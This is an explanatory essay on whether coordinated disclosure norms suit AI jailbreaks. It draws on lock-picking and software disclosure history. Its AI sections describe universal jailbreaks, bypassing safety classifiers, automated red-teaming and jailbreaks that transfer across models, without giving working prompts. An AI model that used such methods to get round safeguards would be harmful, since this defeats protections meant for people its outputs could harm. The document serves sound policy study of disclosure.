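# Responsible disclosure of AI model flaws when anyone can find them

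## What a disclosure norm is and what it assumes

A disclosure norm is a rule about whom to tell, how much to tell them, and when, after finding a flaw in another party's product. In computing, the usual rule is to tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. AI companies and the people who test their models now have to decide whether that rule suits a newer kind of flaw that many people can find, and that software can find for them.

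Here, a flaw is any property of a system that lets someone make it do harm its maker meant to prevent. The finder may be a person, a company or an automated tool. The maker is whoever can change the system, such as a lock manufacturer, a software company, the volunteers behind a free program or an AI developer.

### The finder's choices

In 2014, researchers at Google and at the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw at around the same time. It was a mistake in OpenSSL, a free library that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. Anyone who knew about the flaw could have kept quiet, sold it to a broker, government or criminal, reported it to the OpenSSL developers, told a government agency, or published the details. The agency might have warned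 banks and hospitals, or it might have saved the flaw for its own spies.

People who find a flaw may have ordinary reasons to keep quiet about it. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the handbook of CERT/CC, an American centre that has handled vulnerability reports since 1988, lists some of them: the finder is busy, the code belongs to someone else, or the product has already reached the end of its life. For those who do act, the guide reduces disclosure to two questions. Everyone who knows of the flaw keeps asking what to do about it and who else needs to know what, and when. The process stops when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody".

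Non-disclosure means keeping the flaw from the public, whether the finder stays silent or sells it to a single buyer. Makers sometimes prefer it because it spares them bad press, and some finders hope that attackers will never learn of a flaw nobody mentions. CERT/CC points out in *Disclosure Choices* that data on the outcomes are scarce because the flaws stay hidden. Full disclosure means publishing the details to everyone at once, with or without a fix, and usually with code that demonstrates the attack. Its supporters argue that customers can then protect themselves and press the maker for a fix, and that other researchers can check the claim.

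Under coordinated disclosure, the usual rule described above, the finder reports a flaw privately, the maker gets time to fix it, and the flaw is then published. The agreed period of secrecy is called the embargo. An older name, "responsible disclosure", is still common, though critics reject it because it implies that anyone who publishes sooner is irresponsible. Disclosure can also be partial. A maker can warn only its own customers, which works badly for a free program whose users it cannot list. A finder can announce that a flaw exists but withhold the technical details, to slow down attackers while users take precautions.

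### From report to publication

In July 2026 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, with the US National Security Agency and partner bodies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, published guidance on how a maker should run the process. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) starts with a policy that the maker publishes before any flaw is found. The policy states where to report flaws, what testing the maker allows, and that the maker will not take legal action against people who search in good faith, a protection called safe harbour.

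The finder then sends the maker a report describing the flaw, ideally with a small demonstration. The maker acknowledges it within a set time, such as two or three business days. Its staff check that the flaw is real, estimate how dangerous it is and rank it against their other work. Engineers then write a fix. CISA advises the maker to show the fix to the finder, who can confirm that it works, and to search the product for other flaws of the same class. The finder and maker may lengthen or shorten the embargo during this work. If several makers share the flaw, or the maker does not reply, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can pass messages between the parties and manage the timetable.

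At the end of the embargo, the maker publishes an advisory describing the flaw, its severity and what users should do. The flaw also gets an entry in a public catalogue, so that everyone refers to it by the same number. Users still have to install the fix, a step that CERT/CC calls deployment and places last in the sequence, after publication. During the patch gap, the time between publication and deployment, attackers can use the advisory to exploit the flaw.

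Some of this is now law. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers to maintain a disclosure policy, and a US directive requires the same of federal civilian agencies. These duties fall on makers and operators. Finders wait before publishing mostly by convention, though contracts also bind those who have joined a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reports on the maker's terms.

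The disclosure of Heartbleed did not follow the usual process. When the OpenSSL team received a second report of the same flaw, it suspected a leak and published quickly. In *Independent Discovery*, CERT/CC treats the case as a failure of coordination, because with a calmer response, more fixes might have been ready on the day the flaw became public.

### What an embargo assumes

An embargo withholds a warning from people who are at risk, so it needs a justification. The usual one rests on five assumptions:

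1. Few others have found the flaw, or will find it before the embargo ends.
2. A fix exists, or the maker can produce one in the time allowed.
3. The finder can work out who the maker is and can reach it.
4. Users will receive the fix, and reasonably soon.
5. Finders expect to do better by waiting than by publishing or selling at once.

If all five assumptions hold, publishing a flaw on the first day would let any attacker use it until it is repaired. Under an embargo, only attackers who discover the flaw on their own can use it during that time, and by assumption there are few of them. The embargo therefore provides protection with little downside, and finders have a motive to agree to it.

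If the first assumption is false, an embargo loses most of its benefit, because the attackers it was meant to hide the flaw from already know about it and only the users don't. CERT/CC says that "If one person can find a vulnerability, somebody else can, too," and published rates of rediscovery in software range from a few per cent to somewhat over a fifth. CISA and its partners concede that, for this reason, long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, and they add that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. A second report during an embargo is evidence about how easy the flaw is to find, and the maker may decide to publish early. CERT/CC recommends that the maker first check that the two finders worked independently, since researchers talk to one another and often look in the same places.

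The norm also assumes that a fix will arrive. If none does, users are as exposed at the end of the embargo as they were at the start, and the delay has only postponed the choice between publishing and keeping quiet. A slow fix may be tolerable if hardly anyone could find the flaw, and a flaw that many people could find may do little damage if the maker can fix it within hours.

Reaching the maker is hard when the flaw lies in a method that many makers use. CERT/CC once issued a notice that carefully altered inputs can cause wrong answers in image classifiers and similar systems trained by gradient descent, the standard technique of correcting a model in many small steps. CERT/CC then had to work out whom to tell. The inventors of the technique could publish more research, but they did not run any of the affected products, and nobody had a list of those who did.

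Whether users receive a fix depends on the kind of product. A company that runs its program on its own servers can often fix it for nearly everyone at once, but fixing a cheap connected device may mean replacing it. It is harder to identify what finders gain by waiting. They may get money from a bounty, credit in the advisory, safety from a lawsuit, or the satisfaction of protecting somebody. Most of those rewards shrink if a rival is likely to publish first.

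### How a jailbreak differs from a bug

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. Because it is trained on a great deal of human writing, the model can often help with tasks the developer does not want it to help with, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network.

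Makers therefore add safeguards, usually in layers, so that if one fails another may hold. Engineers call this defence in depth. Makers train the model further so that it declines harmful requests. They also put filters around it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses what it calls safety classifiers, separate AI systems that run alongside the model and block dangerous uses. Makers also monitor how customers use the service.

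A jailbreak is an input or method that bypasses these safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one kind of answer. Makers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests or, in Anthropic's phrase, "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards".

A jailbreak resembles a software bug, and it would seem to meet CERT/CC's definition of a vulnerability, which covers conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The first difference is where the behaviour comes from. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) contrast traditional software, which follows fixed instructions written by a programmer, with AI systems, which operate on probabilistic rules learned from large amounts of data. Heartbleed was caused by a missing check on the length of a request, which a programmer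 could add, whereas no particular line of a language model lets a jailbreak through.

The maker can collect examples of the attack and train the model to handle them (adversarial training), or it can adjust the filters. Either may make the attack much rarer, but a reworded version could still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over a hundred experts, describes a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch the attacks they have seen and attackers look for new ones. One crowd-sourced effort produced over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The review also reports that many current models resist most of the older methods.

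Because a model's behaviour is probabilistic, the same jailbreak may fail several times and then work on the next attempt. A report that it "works" is therefore incomplete. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend that finders state how often the bad output appears for the relevant inputs. Repairs are uncertain too. A maker can measure that an attack now succeeds less often, but it can't confirm that the flaw is gone by reading a corrected line of code, as it could with conventional software.

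If one system is susceptible to a certain kind of jailbreak, similar systems from other makers often are too. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. This makes early publication more dangerous, since it exposes the products of companies that have not been told about the flaw. It also makes a private report to one company inadequate. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of twelve channels for reporting AI flaws, found that recipients do not pass reports on by default, so the finder has to notify every affected maker separately. Even experienced researchers had trouble working out where to send a report. Notifying everyone who needs to know also brings many parties into the embargo, and embargoes with many parties tend to leak.

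An AI model that runs only on its maker's servers can be easier to protect than ordinary software in one respect: a change to the filters reaches every user at once, so there is hardly any patch gap. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to protect than ordinary software. Their makers cannot recall or update the copies already in circulation, and users can often remove the safeguards without a jailbreak.

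People disagree about how much these differences should matter. Piao and colleagues note that some security researchers think how a failure happens matters less than whether it breaks a security guarantee, and on that view AI flaws need no special category. In practice, many companies exclude jailbreaks from the programmes through which they accept reports of other flaws.

### What automated search changes

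Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws before an enemy does. It takes a lot of labour when done by hand. In the weeks before Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in 2026, it tested the model with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations for thousands of hours in total.

Automated red-teaming uses software, often another AI model, to search for flaws by proposing an attack, checking whether it worked, and trying a variation. A guest on CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* described training AI attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for attempts that succeed. The guest also described jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that then worked directly on the most advanced models. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026),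 researchers sorted over 60 common jailbreaks into a taxonomy, built tools to combine them automatically, and tested the combinations on the flagship models of four companies. They found numerous universal jailbreaks for two of the models and none that worked on the other two.

The most clearly doubtful assumption is that finders are few. Human finders differ in skill and interests, but two people who run the same search program on the same model seem likely to find much the same flaws. Because attacks found on small models can transfer to other models, an attacker can also search privately on their own computer, where the target model's developer can't monitor the search. If the search produces jailbreaks faster than developers can train against them, the assumption of a timely fix weakens too. A finder who suspects that someone else's program will find the same flaw next week also has less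 to gain by waiting.

The existence of the tools does not make any of this inevitable, because makers can run them too, including before release. Two models resisted the jailbreaks, which also suggests that "anyone can find a jailbreak" is false of some products. However, a test built from known methods is weak evidence about resistance to unknown methods.

### Four positions, and what survival would mean

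People who accept all of the above still disagree about what a finder should do. Some would publish openly because they think attackers already know about the flaw or soon will, and secrecy mostly keeps users ignorant. People made the same argument about locks in the nineteenth century. The prevailing view in software is that the finder should tell the maker first and set a deadline, which gives the maker time to repair the flaw and a reason to do it promptly. Others would tell as few people as possible because they think some knowledge does more harm than good in public, however long one waits. This view has a history in physics, cryptography and biology. The fourth position, which is specific to AI, is that jailbreaks fall outside the norm because they differ in kind from the vulnerabilities for which security researchers designed it.

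The question of whether the norm can survive automated search is ambiguous. It could mean whether people will keep following the norm, which one could check by counting how many finders report privately and wait. It could also mean whether the norm will still protect users. Finders might observe an embargo while attackers use the same jailbreak throughout, or they might no longer see a reason to keep an embargo that would help.

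The purpose of a disclosure norm might still apply even if the rule of reporting privately and then publishing in full does not. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process for reducing the attacker's advantage while someone deals with the flaw, and that rule is only one way to do it. *AI Security Leaderboard* took a slightly different approach. The companies received an unredacted version before release, and the public version gave the overall results without the operational details of the successful jailbreaks. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers could request the full text, but the paper set no date for releasing that text to everyone else.

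## Publishing openly: the case made with locks

People who publish flaws openly reject the first assumption behind an embargo, that few others have found the flaw. Lockmakers and their critics have argued over this assumption since at least 1851. Locks are a hard case for publishing openly, because someone usually has to fix a bad design door by door.

Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, a handbook that Charles Tomlinson edited in 1853, put the case in terms that open publishers have repeated ever since. It rests on four premises:

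1. Thieves already know how to open the lock, or will be the first to learn.
2. Buyers do not know, and the people who sell locks will not tell them.
3. A buyer who learns of the flaw can do something about it.
4. Makers improve their locks when somebody exposes them, and seldom otherwise.

If all four are true, thieves learn little they can use from publication, while buyers gain a warning and, in time, a better lock. Hobbs and Dodd wrote that thieves "know already much more than we can teach them". They gave the example of press reports on how London dealers adulterated milk. Timid people feared that the reports would teach the trick to more dealers, but the milkmen already knew it and only the customers learned anything. Hobbs and Dodd argued that open discussion also helps makers, because it makes people curious and "the curiosity stimulates invention". They assumed that buyers could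 act on a warning, which is easier with milk than with a lock that is already in the door.

The book was not neutral. Alfred Charles Hobbs sold locks that competed with the ones he criticised, and he read and corrected every sheet before printing.

### Hobbs in London

Hobbs came to London in 1851 to represent Day & Newell, an American lock company, at the Great Exhibition, the international fair in Hyde Park. Two English locks then had a reputation for being unpickable. Chubb's detector lock, designed in 1818, jammed if someone lifted one of its internal levers too far, so the owner would know about the attempt. Bramah's lock dated from 1785, and his firm kept one in its Piccadilly window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could make an instrument that opened it.

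On 21 July Hobbs wrote to Chubb that he would try to open one of the firm's locks the next day at a house in Westminster, but nobody from Chubb came. The lock was on the iron door of a vault built for valuable papers, and Hobbs had permission to examine only the keyhole. Eleven witnesses certified that he opened the lock within 25 minutes and, at their request, locked it again in seven, without damaging it. Chubb's defenders objected that this was an ordinary lock, not one prepared for a challenge, and Hobbs and Dodd answered that somebody had trusted it to protect valuable papers.

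The Bramah trial was more formal. Three arbitrators had the padlock fixed between boards so that Hobbs could reach only the keyhole, and they sealed up the key. He had the room to himself and a limit of thirty days. He started on 24 July, paused while the parties argued about inspections, and showed two of the arbitrators the open lock on 23 August. By their count he had spent 51 hours in the room over sixteen days.

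Bramah paid the 200 guineas under protest. The firm complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that he had screwed apparatus to the surrounding wood, which he could not have done unnoticed on an iron door. It later added that the lock was about forty years old and worse in three respects than the firm's current locks. The firm put an improved lock in the window with the same offer. According to Hobbs and Dodd, somebody applied to try it and the firm withdrew the challenge. In a later edition, the firm denies this, saying that the lock stayed up for four months and came down because men and boys kept walking in and asking to try it.

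Bramah's objection to the conditions was reasonable, since few burglars get 51 undisturbed hours with a lock. The treatise replied by quoting a lecture in which Chubb described how patiently burglars prepare, watching a bank and bribing its servants. But those burglars used the time to copy keys rather than pick locks.

The makers did improve their locks. Bramah corrected the faults it had found, and Chubb brought out three new designs. One of them relied on a combination of parts that another inventor had patented in 1846, and Chubb now bought the rights. This defence had been available for five years before Hobbs arrived, and the exposure seems to have given Chubb the motive to use it. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), a history based largely on Chubb's archive, also reports a burst of lock patents in the 1850s, though a new patent law encouraged applications at the same time.

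*The Times* had worried that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong people, and some journalists left out the details of Hobbs's methods for that reason. The feared wave of lock-picking did not follow. George Price, a safe-maker, made numerous enquiries and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. A decade later, he reviewed 36 recent safe-breakings and found that two had involved picking. In the most famous robbery of the 1850s, thieves opened Chubb locks with copied keys, and in 1865 a gang got into a London jeweller's safe by hammering wedges into its frame. Churchill argues that the contests may even have done harm by focusing makers on locks while their safes stayed weak.

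This is good evidence that publication was not disastrous, but poor evidence that thieves already knew Hobbs's method. If they had known it and found it useful, Price should have come across more cases. It seems more likely that they had easier ways in.

Most people were not buying these locks anyway. Warded locks, an older type that a simple hooked tool could bypass, stayed in wide use throughout the century because they cost less. Even the treatise withheld a way that a skilful thief might defeat one new lock, saying in a footnote that "for obvious reasons, it is not advisable to publish" the method.

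### Master keys and angry locksmiths

In 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, applied the methods of codebreaking to mechanical locks. Many offices and dormitories have a separate key for each door and a master key that opens them all. Blaze found that someone with one ordinary key and access to its lock could make the master key cheaply and without leaving a trace.

Blaze (2003) says in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* that the details went quietly to the lock trade, the police and security specialists before he published them. When signs appeared that the details were circulating underground, AT&T decided that a public warning would do more good than harm. AT&T admitted in its notice that there was no simple remedy short of giving up master keys. Blaze told the *New York Times*, "There's no way to warn the good guys without also alerting the bad guys".

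In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) describes a flood of letters from furious locksmiths. Most called him a moron, because everybody already knew about the method, and also irresponsible, because it was too dangerous to publish. He thought the two complaints cancelled each other out. They don't quite, because "everybody" meant the trade, and a method that every locksmith knows can still be dangerous when no customer knows about it.

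Locksmiths already knew the technique. Schwartz (2003), in *Master Key Copying Revealed*, the *New York Times* report, quotes the head instructor of master-key classes at Schlage, a large lock company, who taught it and said it had worked for 150 years. Darlington (2003), a former locksmith, recalled in *Master Key Copying Revealed* that he and others had worked out their hotel's master key while attending the annual locksmiths' convention. But Marc Tobias, a lawyer and lock expert who advised the police, told Schwartz that security managers did not know about the technique.

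One argument for staying silent about lock flaws was that users are not the best judges of the threats they face. *Master Key Copying Revealed* (Sassaman, 2003), a reply on a cryptography mailing list, reported this as the prevailing view in physical security. Blaze believed that better lock designs had failed to sell because customers were ignorant of the risk. Schlage's instructor pointed to cost instead. His company recommended harder-to-copy keys that would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of each door, but builders were often told to take a cheaper route. Both accounts could be true, since the builder who chooses a lock is often not the person who will rely on it.

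What happened to burglary afterwards is unknown. Neither Blaze nor his critics produced a count of break-ins by this method, before or after publication.

### Bumping and the hobby clubs

Bumping is a fast way to open many ordinary door locks with a modified key and little training. Security Laboratories' *Lock Bumping* traces the method to an English patent of about 1925 and reports that burglars in Denmark used it in the 1980s. The Danish case is rare direct evidence of thieves knowing a method before the public did.

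Barry Wels and Rop Gonggrijp, members of the Dutch hobby lockpicking club Toool, learned of bumping from a public appearance by Klaus Noch, who sold locks designed to resist it. They refined the technique, and in *Bumping locks* (2005) they gave two reasons for publishing it. The knowledge was already spreading among people who might attack "unknowing victims", and the flaw affected so many brands that no single maker could fix it by working in secret. They also found that expensive locks were often easier to bump than cheap ones, because their smooth, precise parts helped the attacker.

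The paper had practical effects. The Dutch consumers' association wanted to test every lock that carried the police seal of approval. In *Dutch bumpkey test by consumer reports NL*, Wels, posting as Barry (2006), called helping with the test a dream assignment. The published results covered about seventy manufacturers. Most of the locks opened easily, and makers hurried to respond.

In the United States, Tobias warned the postal service and waited four months before publishing his own report. Security Laboratories' *ALOA Response* (2020) reprints the Associated Locksmiths of America's August 2006 statement against him and his colleagues, and his reply. The association said locksmiths had used the technique for 75 years and most burglars had not. It predicted that publicity would now "stimulate the interest of would-be burglars". Tobias replied that criminals had known about the technique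 for quite some time, but also that nobody was claiming an outbreak of burglaries. He wanted the public to know about it, but he also wanted the tools restricted, with a ban on selling ready-made bump keys across state lines.

Neither prediction is easy to check. Snopes, the fact-checking site, called widespread criminal use of bumping questionable. But Wels and Gonggrijp advised people to assume that a careful attacker would leave no telltale traces, so police might well miss it. Forced attacks are easier to count. After burglars in England began snapping locks in two, the Master Locksmith Association obtained West Yorkshire Police figures for 2009 to 2019 and reported a decline since 2012. Nobody seems to have comparable figures for bumping.

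Clubs like Toool treat lockpicking as a sport, with championships. Their rules usually allow members to open only locks that they own or have the owner's permission to open, and never a lock that is in use. These rules restrict how members use their skill but mostly don't cover whom they may teach. Some hobbyists do restrict teaching. Lock Picking 101, the forum where Barry posted, requires special access for its sections on safes, cars and high-security locks. Online videos, however, are open to anyone. Tobias noted in 2006 that many bumping videos were already online, and YouTube channels such as LockPickingLawyer have since shown millions of viewers how quickly popular locks open. The effect of these videos on burglary is unknown.

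### The bicycle lock

The Kryptonite case is the clearest example of exposure forcing a maker to act. In mid-September 2004, cyclists posted on web forums that a ballpoint pen could open Kryptonite's well-known U-shaped locks. In *Crash course in damage control*, a *Boston Globe* interview (Kerber, 2005), the company's general manager said he heard about it at around the same time as everyone else. He couldn't open a lock this way himself, but some of his engineers could.

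Kryptonite published its first statement on 16 September. CNN/Money (2004) reported that the company at first offered only a free replacement part to recent buyers who had registered or kept proof of purchase, and a rebate to owners of older locks. By 22 September it was offering to exchange any lock of the affected type, and the cost reached $10 million. Kryptonite turned down buyers who wanted to sell the returned locks in countries where the news might not have arrived, and destroyed the locks instead.

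The flaw was at least twelve years old. BikeBiz, a trade publication, quoted a distributor who had discussed it on BBC radio in December 1992, when prices for such locks fell overnight. That broadcast was public too, so publication alone had not been enough. In 2004 the news spread much further, which may be why it had more effect. Even then, about 90,000 people had registered for an exchange by the following March, and Kryptonite had sent about 50,000 postage labels. Kerber gives no figure for stolen bicycles.

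### Hotel doors

Open publication is hardest to defend for hotel locks, because guests cannot change them and hotels need months or years to do so. Two episodes, twelve years apart, went very differently.

In July 2012 Cody Brocious, a software developer, presented flaws in Onity's keycard locks at Black Hat, a security conference. Security Magazine's *Hacker Will Expose Potential Flaw in Four Million Hotel Room Locks* (2012) put the number of affected rooms at four to five million. Hotels had no working remedy. That September, thieves robbed rooms at a Hyatt in Houston. According to Hospitality Technology's *Locking Hack Draws Fire for Both Hotel and Vendor*, the company running the hotel believed the thieves had used a device like the one Brocious demonstrated.

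Publication put pressure on the maker. Onity first signalled that hotels would have to pay for a repair. SiliconANGLE's *Onity Announces “Fix” For Vulnerable Hotel Key Card Locks* (2012) reported that by late November the company was offering a permanent fix for free, though it refused to say what the fix was. Large chains began replacing circuit boards, but it is unclear how many of the doors they ever repaired.

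Others knew about the flaw before Brocious. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government’s Ambiguous Role* points out that a training firm had already been teaching selected people, including some government employees, to open these locks covertly. It argues that without Brocious's talk the flaw would almost certainly have stayed a secret among them. The company running the Houston hotel said it learned of the problem only from a *Forbes* article about the research. On this evidence, secrecy had left the hotels unaware of the flaw, and publication then put their guests at risk.

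The researchers who found a flaw in Saflok hotel locks told the maker, dormakaba, before they told the public. According to the timeline carried by Zeus News, they contacted the company in September 2022 and met with it at least thirteen times. The first hotels upgraded in November 2023. In March 2024 the researchers announced that forged keycards could open the doors, but they withheld the full demonstration because of the danger to guests.

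Eighteen months after the first report, hotels had upgraded or replaced 36 per cent of the affected locks, as *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms* reports. More than three million locks were affected, so at least 1.9 million were still vulnerable. Dark Reading's *Millions of Hotel Rooms Worldwide Vulnerable to Door Lock Exploit* explains that some newer models could be updated from the front desk, but most hotels had to visit every lock, reissue the keycards and upgrade the front-desk equipment.

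GCVE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), an entry in the public catalogue of flaws, records that CISA knew of no exploitation two weeks after the announcement. That compares well with Houston, but the robberies there came about two months after the talk, so two weeks is too early to judge. The flaws also differed, so we cannot tell from this comparison how many thefts the secrecy prevented. Onity went from charging for a repair to offering it free within about four months of exposure, while Saflok's first upgrades came after fourteen months of private meetings. During those months, hotels with Saflok locks did not know about the risk, so they could not warn their guests.

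### Which premises hold

The second premise has the best support. Locksmiths taught the master-key method in class without telling customers about it, and a hotel operator learned from a magazine that its own door locks were flawed. Sellers had money and reputation at stake, and some sincerely believed that customers were better off not knowing.

The claim that "thieves already know" is much weaker. In nearly every case, somebody outside the manufacturer knew about the flaw. *Fraser's Magazine* remarked in 1852 that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained how to pick both famous English locks almost twenty years earlier. But the people shown to have known were mostly locksmiths, hobbyists, students and government trainees. Apart from the Danish burglaries, there is little evidence that thieves knew. Open publishers infer that criminals know about a flaw because it is no longer secret,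 but that claim needs its own evidence.

Most of these publications probably did the public little harm because burglars could already force a window and had no use for a clever method. In a hotel corridor, breaking down a door attracts attention, so a quiet electronic opening is more useful to a thief. That may be why publication and theft seem most closely connected in the Onity case. The lock record therefore suggests asking whether a new method would serve criminals better than the ones they already use, and does not justify publishing in every case.

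Public exposure clearly led the lock makers Chubb, Kryptonite and Onity to act, but no one has proved that nothing else would have. Dormakaba produced a fix before the public knew of any flaw, though it was dealing with researchers who were free to publish.

### Publishing jailbreaks

Some people who find AI jailbreaks reason as Hobbs did. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, with code. It described an automated way to find jailbreaks using open-weight models, and the jailbreaks also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the leading companies first but did not wait for a full repair, which nobody knew how to make. They said they published because the method was simple, similar ones had appeared before, and any determined team would eventually have found it. They also wanted people to understand the danger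 before relying more heavily on these models. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous finder who has published many jailbreaks but withheld some, argues that safeguards give a false sense of security and that the public should see what the models can really do.

Critics answer, much as the locksmiths' association did in 2006, that open publication gives the attack to people who could never have found it themselves, before there is a fix. The objection is stronger for AI models than it was for locks, because anyone can copy a text jailbreak and use it from home, perhaps against several companies' models, whereas opening a door takes tools, some practice and a visit to the building. But a fix to a model on its maker's own servers reaches users almost at once, so if the fix keeps working, the dangerous period may last days instead of the years that hotels needed.

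A published lock-picking method adds little for a burglar who can use a crowbar. Similarly, a published jailbreak of a commercial chatbot adds little for someone who can get harmful help from an open-weight model, though it adds a good deal if only the most capable models can provide that help.

The analogy is weakest where the treatise assumes that people who learn of a flaw can protect themselves. A cyclist who hears about the ballpoint pen can buy another lock, but the people whom a jailbroken model might help someone to harm are mostly not its customers and can do little with the news. Publication can benefit them only through the maker, or through governments and businesses that decide how far to trust the model. Those readers need to know that an attack works, how often and on which products. They can usually learn this without seeing the attack itself, and the Saflok researchers gave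 hotel guests roughly this kind of information.

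## Telling the maker first, with a deadline: the compromise in software

A software maker can send a fix to its customers over the internet, which few lockmakers can do. A finder who keeps quiet for a few weeks may therefore give the maker time to protect most users. Supporters of coordinated disclosure add that the finder should set a date and publish then, whether or not the fix is ready, because makers often delay when they can do so without consequences.

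In his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2001) compared disclosure rules by imagining a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw. It rises when someone discovers the flaw, rises again as word spreads, and rises by orders of magnitude once somebody writes a program that lets unskilled people exploit it. A fix reduces the danger but never to zero, because many users don't install it. Schneier, a cryptographer who ran a security company, called the area under this curve the window of exposure and argued that a good rule makes it as small as possible.

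Reporting a flaw privately keeps the risk low while the maker works on a fix, and a deadline keeps the maker from taking years. Whether to use this approach depends on how fast makers work without public pressure and how many attackers already know about the flaw. Security researchers and software companies disagreed about both for more than a decade, and the rule most of them now follow began as a compromise.

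### CERT and the revolt against it

After CERT/CC opened in 1988, people who found software flaws reported them to it. Its staff checked the reports, alerted the makers and published the details once a fix was available, so a maker that produced no fix faced no publicity. According to Schneier, many flaws stayed unfixed for years, and some makers threatened or smeared researchers who went public. Schneier took a side in the debate, but CERT/CC later changed its rule in the direction the critics wanted.

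Bugtraq, a mailing list started in 1993, gave those critics somewhere to publish. Subscribers posted flaws for everyone to read, sometimes with working attack code. Schneier describes full disclosure as a movement "born out of frustration" with the CERT process. Publication embarrassed makers into acting and showed other administrators what to look for on their own machines.

Some Bugtraq subscribers wanted a compromise almost from the start. In November 1994, John DiMarco suggested announcing a flaw only when a patch existed and releasing the remaining details some weeks later, without ready-made attack scripts. Myrto (1994), in *Re: In reply to comments about new policy*, replied with a stricter version, which was to tell the maker, then publish a partial warning that full details would follow in about a week, and then publish everything. Myrto also disliked ready-made scripts but preferred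 them to "the CERT-like approach". The two sides took another six years to trust each other enough to use a timed embargo.

Supporters and opponents of full disclosure were still trading insults in 2000. *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) reported that Marcus Ranum, the founder of a security company, told a conference that full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", meaning unskilled people who run other people's attack programs. He called the people who write those programs weapons dealers. L0pht, a group of hackers, used its website to mock Microsoft for dismissing flaws as theoretical until someone demonstrated them. That October, Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian who had found a flaw in Microsoft's web browser, gave the company 24 hours' notice before publishing it.

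### Two policies in one year

The first written disclosure terms came from a hacker who used the name rain forest puppy. In June 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* (rain forest puppy, 2000) reported makers' complaints that they "were never given a chance" or that finders had broken an unwritten standard of notice. The policy bound only its author, though others were free to copy it. *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0* (rain forest puppy, 2000), released that October, drew on more than 400 suggestions.

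Under the second version, the maker has five working days to answer the finder's first email and must then send an update at least every five working days. The finder may publish if the maker stops replying, but should wait if it keeps in touch and gives sensible reasons for delay. The five-day limit applies only to communication, so a cooperative maker can take as long as it reasonably needs for the repair. In return for waiting, the finder is to get credit in the advisory. The policy discourages payment because a request for money could look like extortion. A maker that withholds credit can expect the same finder to be less patient next time.

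From 9 October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) would publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It would not distribute attack code, because in its experience such code hurt far more people than it helped.

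CERT/CC said that 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet, so a shorter limit would not realistically help. It said that keeping quiet until a fix appeared would not work either, because finders who saw no reliable route to publication felt they had no choice but to publish in an attempt to coerce the maker. The deadline was partly meant to keep finders working within the system. Shawn Hernan, who led the team, told Lemos that the industry "is moving away from polar extremes". CERT/CC has kept the 45-day limit ever since.

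### Culp and Schneier

A year later, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, wanted finders to disclose less. Five computer worms had just spread across the internet, named Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Culp (2001) argued that finders had helped the people who wrote them. Each worm used a flaw for which somebody had published step-by-step instructions, and some used the same file names and code as those instructions.

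Culp then disputed the supposed benefits of publishing such instructions. He argued that administrators could apply a patch or a workaround without understanding the attack. Nor had publication frightened users into protecting themselves, since few had installed the patches, even though some had been available for as much as a year before the worms arrived. He also argued that makers would become less open about flaws if openness always led to attacks. He wanted finders to tell the maker and wait for the patch, for which he proposed no deadline. They would then publish which products were affected, how badly, and what users should do, but leave out the attack instructions.

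Schneier answered in November that a maker can deny a flaw is real if no details are published, and can call it theoretical if there is no demonstration code. Outsiders also use demonstration code to check that a patch works. Culp had compared publication to shouting "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that there actually was a fire. He thought the essay's main weakness was that Culp had asked finders for silence without promising that Microsoft would quickly fix what they reported.

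Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their tone suggests. Schneier wanted finders to give the maker a few weeks' notice. He thought it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to hand out easy-to-use attack programs, and he opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control. But he wanted the finder to decide when to publish if the maker had not produced a fix, whereas Culp left the timing to the maker.

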